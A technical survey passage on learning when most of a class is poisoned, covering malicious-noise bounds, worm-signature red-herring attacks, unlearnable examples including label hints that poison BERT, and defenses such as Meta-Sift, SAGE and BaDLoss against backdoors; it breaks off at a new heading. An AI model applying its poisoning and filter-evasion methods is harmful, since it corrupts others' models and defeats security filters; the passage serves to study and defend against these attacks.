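Long before list-decodable learning, theorists asked how much poisoned data a learner could tolerate if it had to give a single answer. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study a learner that requests examples of each class. On each request, an all-knowing adversary supplies the example instead with a fixed probability, the class share ε, which applies to both classes. Their main limit comes from a pair of worlds like the ones above, except that the adversary writes only a small part of the data.

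An adversary can make two different worlds produce the same training data, on average. In this example there are four kinds of message, u, v, w and x. In one world the target writes u and v, and everyone else writes w and x. In the other the target writes w and v, and everyone else writes u and x. The kinds u and w are rare, each making up 10% of the honest messages in its class. The adversary writes one example in eleven in each class, always choosing the rare kind that doesn't belong there. In both worlds, every eleven examples then contain, on average, nine v, one u and one w in the target's class, and nine x, one u and one w in the ordinary class. Whatever a classifier decides about u is wrong in one of the two worlds, and in that world it misclassifies 10% of one class's honest messages.

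In general, a learner that must keep its error on each class below τ can only tolerate a class share smaller than

τ/(1 + τ).

Kearns and Li show that a learner can guarantee an error of 10% only if the poisoned share is below about 9%. With a third of each class poisoned, no learner can guarantee an error below one half. These limits hold however much data and computing time the learner has. The same error bounds apply to larger shares, including a majority, because an adversary with more influence than it needs can submit clean data part of the time.

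However, the proof depends on the adversary writing in both classes. If the ordinary class contained only honest data, w would appear there only in the first world and u only in the second, so the two worlds could be told apart. The collector's ordinary class probably contains mostly honest data, so this limit is less severe for the collector than the formula suggests.

A learner that uses only the target's class gives up that advantage, and Kearns and Li prove a stricter limit for it. Suppose the right rule is a list of features that a message must have or lack, chosen from n yes-or-no features. To keep its error within τ with high probability, the learner can tolerate only a poisoned share below τ/(n − 1). With 101 features and a permitted error of 10%, that limit is one example in a thousand, or two of the target's 2,000 messages.

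Kearns and Li also show that, with enough computing time, a learner can come within a constant factor of their general limit. The learner searches every rule and picks one that disagrees with the fewest examples, which works as long as the share is below τ/4. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) confirms that this still holds.

Some adversaries can see the whole dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt, while others can corrupt only a random selection. The target is closer to the first kind, since it decides which messages to falsify. Being able to choose gives an adversary no essential advantage against learners with unlimited time, or against efficient learners that must work for any distribution of the data. If the distribution is fixed in advance, the advantage against efficient learners can be arbitrarily large, assuming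 that certain standard cryptographic tools exist.

### When every label is right

Malicious noise includes wrong labels, which the target can't produce. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, consider an attacker that knows the training set and the test input. It can add any number of correctly labeled examples but can't alter or remove the honest ones.

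An attacker who adds only correctly labelled examples can't raise the overall error much. Any learner that fits all its training data still has an error of roughly d/m, where m is the number of honest examples and d (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the learner's family of rules is. But the attacker may be able to cause an error on one particular input. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, each rule labels one interval (possibly empty) positive and everything else negative, and the correct label is always negative. If the learner returns the longest interval consistent with the data, the attacker can add negatives everywhere except around the test input. The longest gap is then around that input, so the learner labels it positive. This works for almost every input. A learner that returns the shortest consistent interval is safe on all but about 1/m of inputs.

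The cautious strategy is to call an input positive only if every rule that fits the data labels it positive. This works for any family of rules in which the overlap of two rules is also a rule. Correctly labeled examples added by the attacker can enlarge the positive region, but never beyond the true one, so they can only correct the learner's mistakes. For linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, however, no number of honest examples is enough to protect the learner if they can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. If there is a gap around the boundary, the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

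Blum and colleagues also consider an attacker who can add at most t examples. A learner then needs at most about dt/τ honest examples, and for some families of rules no learner can succeed with fewer. With t = 1,800, d = 10 and a permitted error τ of 10%, that is about 180,000 honest examples.

The results for cautious learners put no limit on the poisoned share, so they hold for ε = 0.9 or 0.999 if enough honest examples remain. But they assume that an input's content determines its label, which isn't true of messages, since almost anyone might write "see you at six". The assumption also implies that if the target's decoys are about an invented shipment, every message about that shipment is the target's, so attributing a stranger's message about it to the target doesn't count as a false alarm.

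At ε = 1 the guarantee no longer covers the target, because it requires honest examples from the same source as the messages the classifier will later receive. A cautious learner would then recognise the target only in messages that resemble its decoys.

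## Cases in which an adversary wrote the whole class

Worm authors and people who post photographs online have both been in the target's position. They produce every example in a class, someone else labels the examples correctly, and they want the resulting classifier to fail. Experiments on both cases show how badly a classifier can do when a class has no honest examples, and how much adding a few helps.

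### Worm signatures

A computer worm spreads by sending copies of itself to other machines. A signature is a pattern that all the copies share, so a network filter can use it to block them. *Paragraph* describes attacks on Polygraph, which generates signatures for worms that scramble most of their code so that no two copies look alike.

Polygraph's simplest learner lists every string of bytes that occurs in all the samples collected so far, and the filter blocks any traffic that contains all of those strings. This works against a scrambled worm because the worm has to exploit a specific flaw in the software it attacks, and for many flaws every working copy must contain certain strings.

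The worm's author can't remove these strings but can add others. Suppose every copy also contains 400 made-up strings that do nothing. Because they occur in all the samples, they all go into the signature, and the author only has to leave one out of new copies to get past the filter. The filter then misses every new copy until the learner receives a sample without that string and produces a shorter signature. The author then leaves out another string. The paper calls this the dropped red herring attack.

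A simpler version doesn't require the author to watch for new signatures. Each copy contains each of α spurious strings with probability p. (Here α is a number of strings, not the honest fraction of a class.) The chance that a given string occurs in all of s samples is p^s, so about αp^s spurious strings end up in the signature. A new copy contains all of these with probability p^(αp^s), and the expected miss rate is

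F = 1 − p^(αp^s).

If each copy contains each of α = 400 spurious strings with probability p = 0.995, about 400 × 0.995^200 ≈ 147 of those strings remain in the signature after 200 samples. A new copy contains all 147 with probability 0.995^147 ≈ 0.48, so the filter misses about 52% of copies. After 500 samples, about 33 spurious strings remain and the miss rate is about 15%.

| Samples collected | p = 0.9 | p = 0.995 | p = 0.999 | Dropping one string per update |
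|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 85% | 33% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| 200 | 0% | 52% | 28% | 100% |
| 500 | 0% | 15% | 22% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1% | 14% | 0% |

The adversary has to guess how many samples the learner will have, because the best choice of p for s samples is e^(−1/s). With that choice, α spurious strings give a miss rate of 1 − e^(−α/(es)), which falls as the class grows. With 2,000 samples, 400 spurious strings can raise the miss rate to at most about 7%, and a miss rate of one half would take nearly 3,800.

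Newsome and his co-authors tested the formula on a real attack against a web server. The attack already needed 800 bytes of padding, so they replaced the padding with 400 two-byte strings without making the attack larger. The measured miss rates matched the predicted ones.

They also simulated an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines. The worm tries internet addresses at random, and the learner monitors 1,000 of them. Between one sample and the next, the worm infects about 0.1% of the machines still uninfected. The learner needs five samples to detect a scrambled worm without spurious strings, which by then has infected 4,990 machines, or about 0.5%. If the worm drops its 400 strings one at a time, the learner needs 400 samples, by which time the worm has infected 1 − 0.999^400, or 33%. The random version with p = 0.999 infected 30.5%. These figures make the defense look better than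 it would be in practice, because the simulation assumes that every new signature reaches every machine instantly.

No filter from the earlier sections would have helped, because every sample was a real copy of the worm with the correct label, so there was no outlier to find. Polygraph's clustering step, which is meant to handle mislabelled traffic, can't help either. If it puts all the worm samples in one cluster, the signature is the same as before. If it splits them into several, each cluster's signature includes at least as many spurious strings as the single signature, so together they catch no more copies than it would.

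Other learners resisted these two attacks better. Hamsa, a similar system, stops adding strings once a signature matches few enough ordinary samples. After 100 samples, it missed 5% of copies, while Polygraph missed 70%. Polygraph's Bayes learner resisted both attacks because it sets its threshold on ordinary traffic. For each string in a message, it divides the string's frequency in worm samples by its frequency in ordinary ones, then multiplies these ratios to score the message.

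A third attack defeats the Bayes learner. Suppose ten strings occur together in 5% of ordinary requests, and the worm's author puts a random three of the ten in each copy. Each string is then six times as common in worm samples as in ordinary traffic. Because the learner treats the strings as independent evidence, a worm copy gets a factor of 6³ = 216 from its three strings, while an ordinary request with all ten gets 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. These ordinary requests score higher than the worm unless the worm's necessary strings occur in fewer than about one in 280,000 ordinary requests. If they score higher, the defender can either block 5% of ordinary traffic or let every copy through, and more samples don't help. The target could do the same by using a few terms of a profession's jargon in each decoy, so that the learner scores real members of the profession higher than the target.

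The worm results are in some ways too optimistic for a collector of messages. A worm's author eventually runs out of spurious strings, and the remaining signature is accurate because the worm needs its exploit, but a message need not contain any fixed feature. If the collector applied Polygraph's rule to the target's class, and the target had varied each of its habits at least once, no feature would occur in all 2,000 messages, so the signature would be empty and match everything. Real writers have habits they don't notice, so some features might survive, but nothing forces the writers to keep those habits in their other messages.

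*Paragraph* recommends running the vulnerable software and recording which parts of a worm make the attack succeed, since spurious strings don't affect whether it succeeds. For messages, the closest equivalent is probably checking whether a meeting announced in a message took place, which requires outside information.

The worm also can't hide its changes from the learner. It tries addresses at random and can't avoid the ones the learner monitors, so samples without the dropped string keep arriving. In world B, the target's changes never reach the learner, because the phrase is missing only from messages that the collector doesn't receive. Newsome and his co-authors also suggest learners with a proven limit on the number of mistakes, but such a learner improves only if somebody reports each mistake to it.

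### Photographs that teach a model nothing

Some people alter their own photographs before posting them, so that a model trained on them will fail on unaltered ones. Researchers call the altered photographs unlearnable examples. They call the owner the defender and the person who trains on the photographs the attacker, which reverses the usual roles in work on poisoning. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) describes the standard setting, in which the person training the model has all the altered photographs and none of the originals. A collector who has only the target's tapped channel is in the same position.

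Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed a way of making such pictures. They change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, which people can't see. To find the changes δ for a picture x with label y, they solve

min over θ of E[ min over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where f_θ is a network with parameters θ and L is its error. In practice they train the network for a few steps, adjust the pixels to make its error as small as possible, and repeat. Training changes a model in response to its errors, so a picture on which the error is already close to zero has almost no effect. The noise can differ from picture to picture, or all the pictures in a class can share one pattern. A shared pattern works much like the phrase "as we discussed" in the target's messages, since it predicts the label perfectly and is absent from everything the model will see later.

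A network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images labelled 95% of the test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 16% when all the training images carried the shared noise and to 20% when the noise differed from image to image, compared with 10% for guessing.

These results depend on altering the whole training set. Huang and colleagues also used the shared noise to alter only a random part of it, and compared a network trained on this mixture with one trained on the clean part alone.

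| Share of images altered | Accuracy, trained on the mixture | Accuracy, trained on the clean part alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 20% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| 40% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| 60% | 91.1% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 87.2% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 16.4% | none |

With a fifth of the images left clean, accuracy rose from 16% to 87%. The network still learned very little from the altered images, but they did no harm, and the clean ones were enough. Presumably the network learned to rely on the noise when it was present and on the image content otherwise. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) confirms that existing methods protect less when the owner alters only part of the data. Its own method comes closest to a more modest goal, which is that adding the altered images leaves accuracy the same as training on the clean ones alone.

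This is encouraging for a collector with a poisoned majority, but the two cases differ. An altered picture is designed to have no effect, whereas a decoy is designed to have the wrong effect. The clean fifth of CIFAR-10 also contains about 1,000 pictures for every label, while the target's class has only 200 honest messages, against 98,000 ordinary ones.

Huang and colleagues altered every training picture of a bird and left the other nine classes alone. When they added the same noise to every bird picture, the network mislabelled almost all the clean test pictures of birds, and the other classes were hardly affected.

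They found the same with faces. They altered all the training photographs of 50 people in a dataset of more than 10,500, using noise they had generated from a different set of faces. The trained model recognised clean photographs of those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. The photographs' owners did not need to see the rest of the training set or know anything about the model.

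A second kind of face model was much harder to fool. It judges whether two photographs show the same person, rather than naming the person, and it still did this well for the 50 people, though less well than for the others. It had learned to compare faces from the other 10,525 people. A collector could likewise learn from the ordinary class how writers differ from one another, but would need a genuine message from the target to compare with each new message.

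### How later training methods weakened the effect

Huang and colleagues found weaknesses in their own method. With all of CIFAR-10 altered, data augmentation, which trains on randomly changed versions of each picture, raised accuracy to as much as 59%. Adversarial training raised it to 79%. This technique changes each training picture in whatever small way most increases the model's error, so the model can't rely on faint patterns.

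Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* that networks learn both the content and the noise early in training, but that the first layers then come to favour the noise and pass it on to the deeper ones. They designed a staged training procedure to prevent this, and report that it overcame all the leading methods of the time for making data unlearnable.

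Starting from a pretrained model also helps. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet on fully altered CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 62% with Huang and colleagues' noise and ranged from 23% to 83% across six older methods, compared with 84% when it was fine-tuned on clean pictures.

The paper also describes a stronger method for the owners. For each class, it computes noise that makes a pretrained network give that class's label to pictures of other things. Adding this noise to correctly labelled training pictures cut the pretrained network's accuracy to 14%. Heavy image compression brought accuracy back up to 68% but visibly damaged the pictures.

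Even this noise stopped working when some pictures were clean. When 90% of the pictures were altered, the same share as in the target's class, the pretrained network reached 72% accuracy, compared with 68% when it trained only on the clean 10%. When all the pictures were altered, accuracy fell to 14%.

Pretraining provides outside information. A model pretrained on thousands of other bird images can recognise a bird despite the noise. Language models learn a lot about how people write in general, which should help with common subjects and styles. But they don't learn how the target writes when it isn't being watched unless their training data included its genuine writing.

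### Provable versions

These results all come from tests on particular networks, so a new training method can overturn them. Two recent papers try to prove results about unlearnable data instead.

*Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) gives an upper limit on the accuracy a model can reach on clean data after training on altered data.

1. Train a network, the surrogate, on the altered data.
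2. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to its parameters many times, and measure the accuracy of each resulting network on clean data.
3. Take a high percentile of these accuracies as the limit.

The limit applies with probability q to networks obtained by adding the same noise to parameters whose distance from the surrogate's is at most η. The percentile to use is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For q = 0.9 and η = σ, this is the 98.9th percentile.

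The limit applies only to networks whose parameters are close to the surrogate's. A collector who starts from a different network, or trains in a different way, can end up with parameters too far away. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat such collectors separately, testing the method against them without proving a limit. They also show that small changes to a poor model's parameters can make it much more accurate. They took a network trained on Huang and colleagues' altered pictures, which was right about 10% of the time, and trained it further on 5–10% of the clean CIFAR-10 images while allowing only small changes to its parameters. Its accuracy rose to nearly 80%.

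Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, start from the Bayes error, which is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have. For inputs x and labels c it is

E[1 − max over c of p(c | x)].

The Bayes error is zero when every input can have only one label, and it grows as the classes overlap more. Zhang and colleagues alter images so that different classes lie closer together in a network's representations. They prove that, with small enough steps, this never lowers the estimated Bayes error of the training set, even if some images must stay clean. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from about 6% to 25%.

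Training only on Zhang and colleagues' altered pictures gave 28% accuracy. When half of the pictures were altered, accuracy was 70%, while the clean half alone gave 91%. In the same test, Huang and colleagues' noise raised accuracy slightly, to 93%. Zhang and colleagues' pictures therefore do harm in a mixture, which makes them more like decoys, and a collector who could identify them would do better to throw them away.

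The proof concerns an estimate of how much the altered classes overlap, not a trained model's accuracy on clean pictures. With a Bayes error of 25%, a classifier could still be right 75% of the time on data like the altered set, so that error alone can't explain an accuracy of 28% on clean pictures. Adversarial training recovered much of the lost accuracy, reaching 74.5%. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) groups Wang and colleagues' method with others that try to keep the noise effective against defensive training, which seems about right. The guarantees make the owner's protection more reliable, but they don't prove that a collector must fail.

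### From pictures to messages

*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) cites versions of the technique for text, music, medical data and graphs. In *Make Text Unlearnable*, Li, Liu and Gao (2023) applied Huang and colleagues' method to film reviews, news articles and questions about a passage, changing one word in each text. A computer search chose the word that most reduced a model's error, and it tended to choose one near the end.

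The search was unnecessary because it kept choosing the same few words. In one set of changes to news articles, each of the four subjects had its own five words that accounted for at least 91% of the changes, and no two subjects shared a word. Li, Liu and Gao therefore replaced the search with a fixed hint for each label, which anyone can add by hand. They report that the hints worked on BERT, a pretrained language model, and that they also worked when an owner applied them to only one class or when only some people used them.

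This is the closest measured case to the target's, and it suggests the target would need no technical skill. The collector might notice a single phrase, such as "as we discussed", in every message. If the target rotated five words among its usual subjects, the pattern would be harder to see but just as useful to a model.

The methods that weaken unlearnable pictures all rely on the original picture still being there under the noise. A genuine message with a hint added to it also keeps its original content. A collector who suspected hints could remove the words that predict the label too well, or replace words at random during training, and the target's real subjects and phrasing would remain. But the 1,800 decoys in the running example are about invented subjects, such as meetings that never took place, so removing a suspicious phrase from one leaves a message that is still about something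 invented.

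## Adding trusted examples of the target

A trusted example is one that the collector knows the adversary did not influence. A handful of them can resolve ambiguities that remain after a learner has seen 2,000 untrusted messages. *Learning from Untrusted Data* shows how a learner can return a short list of candidate answers when most of its data may be false. It also defines a semi-verified model, in which the learner gets n untrusted examples and k verified ones. An unknown fraction α of the untrusted examples comes from the target distribution, as do all of the verified examples. The learner uses the untrusted examples to narrow the possibilities to a list, then uses the verified ones to choose from it.

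### Picking one candidate out of ten

Suppose again that the decoys imitate nine invented people, so that the collector has ten candidate averages and only one of them is honest. It can average its k trusted messages and choose the nearest candidate. If honest messages follow a Gaussian distribution with spread σ in every direction, and the candidates lie at least Δ apart, the chance of choosing wrongly among m candidates is at most

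(m − 1) × Φ(−Δ√k / 2σ),

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This value of Φ shrinks exponentially as k grows, so k only has to grow with the logarithm of m. With candidates 2σ apart and a permitted error of 5%, the collector needs seven trusted messages for ten candidates, eight for twenty and 16 for a thousand. With ten candidates 5.5σ apart, a single trusted message picks the right one at least 97% of the time.

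The formula treats the right candidate as exact, so it overstates the method's accuracy. When a tenth of the class is honest and each representation has 200 numbers, the guarantee for the list allows the right candidate an error of about 5.5σ. The average of seven trusted messages alone is typically σ√(200/7), or about 5.3σ, from the true average, so in that worst case the untrusted messages add almost nothing. They add a lot if the honest messages form a separate group, because the seven trusted messages then identify that group, and averaging its 200 members reduces the error to about 1σ. Reaching that error with trusted messages alone would take 200 of them.

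Trusted messages can also help show whether the class contains any honest messages at all, which the audit couldn't determine. The average of the seven trusted messages should lie about 5.3σ from the right candidate. If every candidate on the list is at least 5.5σ from the target's real style, the average will be at least 7.7σ from the nearest candidate, and the collector can conclude that the right one is missing. This test fails if the target writes its decoys in its normal style and lies only about the facts, because a group of decoys would then match the trusted messages.

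The collector can't simply take its seven messages from the class, because seven picked at random would all be honest only about once in 11 million tries. *Learning from Untrusted Data* uses the same arithmetic to replace a small verified set with a list of candidates. If k verified examples are enough to learn from, the learner can instead draw many random sets of k untrusted examples. About one in (1/α)^k of those sets will be entirely honest, where α is the honest fraction of the data. With α = 0.1 and k = 3, the list has about 1,000 candidates.

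### Crowds with a dishonest majority

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, worked out how small the honest fraction can get before the untrusted data become useless. In their setting there are n yes-or-no questions, and each of many reviewers answers r of them, chosen at random. A fraction α of the reviewers are reliable and the rest may answer however they like. If the reliable ones make no mistakes, a fixed number of verified answers, which doesn't grow with n, is enough to recover nearly all the others as long as

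α > 1/2^r.

If each reviewer answers ten questions, it is enough for slightly more than one reviewer in 1,024 to be reliable. If a tenth of reviewers are reliable, as in the target's class, each has to answer at least four questions. The number of reviewers needed is on the order of n^r, where n is the number of questions and r is the number each reviewer answers. For 100 questions and r = 4, that is about 100 million reviewers.

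The case r = 2 shows where the limit comes from. Two questions have four possible pairs of answers, and every reliable reviewer gives the correct pair. If exactly a quarter of the reviewers are reliable, the others can split themselves evenly among the three wrong pairs. Every pair is then equally common, so the data contain "no useful information". If slightly more than a quarter are reliable, the correct pair always makes up more than a quarter of the answers. At least one wrong pair then makes up less than a quarter, so the learner can rule it out. Doing this for every pair of questions leaves a limited number of possibilities, and the learner uses the verified answers to choose among them.

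Verified answers are more useful if the learner can choose what to verify. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) considers a learner that gets labels from hired workers, most of whom may be adversaries, and can also ask an expert who is always right.

1. Give each example to many workers.
2. Accept the majority's label if the majority is larger than the dishonest workers could form by themselves.
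3. Otherwise ask the expert, drop every worker who gave the wrong label, and start again.

If a fifth of the workers are honest and make no errors, at most 80% of the labels for an example can be wrong. The algorithm leaves a margin by accepting a label only when at least 95% of the sampled workers agree. When fewer agree, at least 5% of them must be wrong, and an expert's answer shows which ones to remove. Dishonest workers must therefore label correctly or be removed, and the honest share rises until it is a clear majority. The expert answers on the order of 1/α questions, regardless of the dataset's size. Honest workers may make mistakes, but their error rate on any example must stay below α/16, which is 1.25% if a fifth of the workers are honest.

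Zeng and Shen assume that the adversary corrupts only labels and the learner controls the content, which is the reverse of the situation in the target's class. Dropping whole sources also can't help when the class has only one source. But the idea of checking where answers disagree carries over. A collector with ten candidates could train a classifier on each, find messages that the ten classify differently, and focus on establishing who really wrote them.

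### When no honest messages are left

According to *Learning from Untrusted Data*, untrusted data clearly can't reduce the need for trusted data if nothing is known about them. At ε = 1 the target's class is in exactly this position. Suppose the target writes all 2,000 messages in the style of an invented person, without drawing on its own habits. Let T be those messages, V the trusted ones, and D₁ and D₂ two theories of how the target really writes. T is equally likely under both theories, so

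P(V, T | D₁) / P(V, T | D₂) = P(V | D₁) / P(V | D₂).

Only the trusted messages affect the odds between the theories, so the collector would learn as much about the target if it deleted the class.

The model must then learn the target mainly from the trusted messages, with some help from the ordinary class, which still shows how writers differ from one another. In the 200-number example, averaging 20 trusted messages gives an error of about 3.2σ, and reducing it to 1σ takes 200. A collector with seven trusted messages is therefore in a very different position if the class holds 200 honest messages than if it holds none.

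### What counts as trusted

A trusted message has to come from a time or channel in which the target was not tailoring its messages for the collector to see. A correct label is not enough, since all 1,800 decoys are correctly labeled.

The semi-verified model also requires verified examples to come from the same distribution as the honest data. A genuine old love letter, for example, may reveal little about how its author writes when arranging a shipment. Ten messages from one conversation are also closer to one independent sample of the target's writing than to ten.

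Trusted messages could come from several places, and each can fail in its own way.

- **Older messages**, from before the target had any reason to deceive a collector, depend on getting the date right.
- **A channel the target believes is private** stops being a source once the target suspects otherwise, and the collector may not notice when that happens. People may also write differently there.
- **Copies from someone the target wrote to** are only as good as that person, who may be cooperating with the target or passing on a selection. The target may also have written to them because it expected them to talk.
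- **Messages that had to work**, such as an order to a supplier, can't be wrong about the goods or the wrong goods will arrive. But the phrasing around the order is as free as a worm's spurious strings.
- **Messages that later events confirm** are true, but the target may still have written them in an unnatural way. It could hold every meeting it announces and still put "as we discussed" in each announcement.

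Checking messages against events is better for spotting decoys than for confirming that a message is honest. If a meeting never happened, that is decent evidence of a decoy, although people also cancel real meetings.

### One bad example in a hundred

The harm from mistakenly trusting a fake message depends on how the collector uses the trusted set. If seven trusted messages only vote on which of ten candidates is right, the target has to get four fakes into the set to be sure of controlling the result. The collector then needs a clean majority among seven messages instead of 2,000, and seven are few enough to investigate one by one. Defenses that train on their trusted examples are much more vulnerable to fakes.

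Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, added some poisoned examples to the set of clean examples that each of five defenses relies on. One defense filters poisoned images out of a dataset by their frequency patterns, and another, MNTD, detects backdoored models. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU remove backdoors from a trained model, and MW-Net learns from data with many wrong labels.

| Defense | Measure | Bad examples in the trusted set | Pure set | Contaminated set | Guessing or no defense |
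|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | poison filtered out | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD | detection score (AUC) | 10 of 1,000 | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% |
| Neural Cleanse | attack success | 30 of 1,000 | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
| I-BAU | attack success | 8 of 1,000 | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net | accuracy | 20 of 100 | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

According to the paper's abstract, all five defenses deteriorate dramatically when less than 1% of the trusted set is poisoned. The table supports this only for I-BAU. The trusted sets were exactly 1% poisoned for two of the others and 3% poisoned for Neural Cleanse, while MW-Net kept more than half of its advantage with a fifth of its trusted set mislabelled. But one bad image in 100 made the frequency detector worse than guessing, and it is hard to guarantee fewer mistakes than that when assembling a trusted set.

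I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both put a reconstructed trigger on some of the trusted images and retrain the model to ignore it. I-BAU adds the trigger to fewer images, so according to Zeng and colleagues the poisoned ones can more easily counteract the retraining. These tests used ordinary backdoor images and wrong labels, the kinds of poison people notice most easily.

Zeng and colleagues also ran the inspection test in which 48 experts missed over 86% of the poisons with altered content and correct labels. Random guessing would have missed about 90%, because each set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures contained 100 poisoned ones. The experts did much better when labels were wrong, missing 8% of the pictures whose only fault was a wrong label and about 11% of those that also had altered content. They also rejected 9% of the clean pictures.

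At these rates, if a set kept every picture the experts accepted, about 1% of it would be poisoned where labels were wrong, the same level that broke the frequency detector. Where labels were right, about 9.5% would be poisoned, barely less than the 10% the experts started with.

### Extracting a clean set from poisoned data

Zeng and colleagues wanted to find clean examples without a trusted source, but existing filters were not precise enough. One filter picked 100 images from a class that was 90% clean, and all 100 were poisoned.

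Meta-Sift is based on the idea that a model trained only on clean data will do badly on poisoned data. It therefore looks for the split of the dataset where a model trained on one part makes the largest possible errors on the other. Trying every split is impossible, so a small second network gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the model and the weights together. The defender repeats this several times, weights randomly altered copies of each image, and keeps the images with the highest average weights in each class.

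In each of the twelve attacks tested, Meta-Sift took minutes to pick 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, none of them poisoned. The attacks poisoned 10% to 33% of a class, and the result was the same at 40%. The selected images also worked as a trusted set. With them, the frequency detector filtered out 88.5% of the poison from one backdoor, compared with 89.3% with a truly clean set and 44.9% with a random sample of the poisoned data.

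Meta-Sift assumes that less than half of each class is poisoned. An appendix describes a test with more than 50% poison, although the results table gives the share as exactly 50%. Meta-Sift failed on every attack in this test. Its selections contained 24% to 63% as much poison as a random choice, so about 12% to 32% of the images it picked from a poisoned class were poisoned.

When half the examples are poisoned, the split works equally well in both directions, because a model trained only on poison also does badly on clean data. Meta-Sift breaks the tie by keeping most examples in the training part. With 1,800 decoys and 200 honest messages, it would probably return a consistent set of decoys. Zeng and colleagues call poisoning the majority a less practical attack, since it would mean controlling 200 million pictures in a training set of 400 million. Here, though, the target only has to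 write its own messages. Meta-Sift could still help with the ordinary class, where the target's share is small.

### Small trusted sets in practice

Han and colleagues use far fewer trusted examples and include some known poisons among them. Their method, SAGE, first trains a network on a separate dataset to place similar images close together, and never trains on the trusted examples at all. It scores an untrusted image x by comparing it with each verified image j:

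score(x) = Σ over verified poisons of exp(τ · sim(x, j)) / Σ over all verified images of exp(τ · sim(x, j)),

where sim measures similarity and τ controls how much the closest images dominate. SAGE removes x if the score is at least one half.

On CIFAR-10, the verified set had 22 images, two clean ones for each of the ten labels and two poisons. Against three attacks that aimed to get one picture misclassified, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and cut the attacks' success to 5% or less. It removed at most 2% of the training data, although a third to a half of what it removed was clean. It did less well against backdoors, where attack success fell from 91% to 13% in the best case and from 94% to 46% in the worst.

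The 500 poisons made up 10% of a class. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 500 images per class, the attack used 250 poisons, or half of a class if they all shared one label. SAGE found only 126 of them on average, but that was enough to cut attack success from 30% to 10%.

SAGE's score doesn't depend on how many poisons the class contains, so the method doesn't need a clean majority. In principle, a collector could use it at ε = 0.9 with as few as six verified messages, two honest ones from each class and two proven decoys. It does assume that the verified poisons resemble the rest, and Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could undermine this by making the poisons more varied. If the attacker writes as nine invented people, two verified decoys can't represent them all, and a decoy in the style of an invented person they don't cover might be no closer to them than to the honest messages.

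Han and colleagues did not test what happens if a poison gets into the verified clean images, but the formula suggests what would happen. Suppose all decoys are about equally similar to one another and everything else is too distant to count. If one decoy is wrongly listed as honest, the other decoys score 2/3 and SAGE still removes them. If two are wrongly listed, the score drops to 1/2, and any remaining weight on the other verified messages lowers it further, so SAGE keeps every decoy.

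*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) uses 250 trusted clean examples to defend against several backdoors at once. Its method, BaDLoss, trains a model for 30 passes through the data and records the model's error on every example after each pass. Poisoned examples tend to have unusual records, because the model learns them either faster or more slowly than clean ones. BaDLoss compares each record with the 50 most similar records among the trusted examples, discards the 40% of the data that differ most, and trains a new model on the rest.

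With BaDLoss, seven backdoors in CIFAR-10 succeeded 8% of the time on average, compared with 64% under other defenses. Six backdoors in a traffic-sign dataset succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 84%. BaDLoss did worse against single attacks on the traffic signs, which still succeeded 33% of the time. About 8% of CIFAR-10 and 10% of the traffic signs were poisoned. Each attack aimed at a different label, so the poisoned share of each attacked class averaged roughly 10% in CIFAR-10 and 40% in the traffic signs.

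Alex and colleagues warn that BaDLoss may discard too much of a small class. In the running example, if the 250 trusted messages reflected the whole training set, only five would be from the target. An honest message from the target would then be compared with 50 messages, at least 45 of them ordinary, so it would probably look anomalous. The method would discard 40,000 messages, twenty times the size of the target's class. To avoid this, the collector would need at least 50 trusted messages from the target.

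| Method | Trusted examples | Highest poisoned share of a class |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Sift | none | 50%, where it failed |
| SAGE | 22 on CIFAR-10, including two poisons | 10% on CIFAR-10, about 50% on Tiny ImageNet |
| BaDLoss | 250 | on average about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on traffic signs |
| Pruning dishonest workers | on the order of 1/α verified labels | 80% of workers, in a proof |

A collector whose class may be 90% poisoned is therefore relying on theory, or on experiments that stopped at about one half.

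Trusted messages can also be used for testing, at any ε. A collector with 22 of them could use seven to choose among ten candidates and keep the other 15 out of training. If the finished classifier recognised all 15, the collector could say with 95% confidence that it misses at most 18% of such messages. Adding the same 15 messages to the training data would help little if the class already contained a clean group of 200.

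## Using collection dates and independent sources

Messages from before the target had any reason to deceive could serve as trusted examples, but the collector often doesn't know when the deception began. It does know when each message arrived, and the target can't easily falsify that. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, build a defense on such dates that assumes no limit on the number of poisoned examples. They point out that producing more poison often takes little effort, because an attacker can keep posting or pose as many users. However, an attacker who starts today can't add messages with last year's arrival dates.

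### Measuring an attack in months

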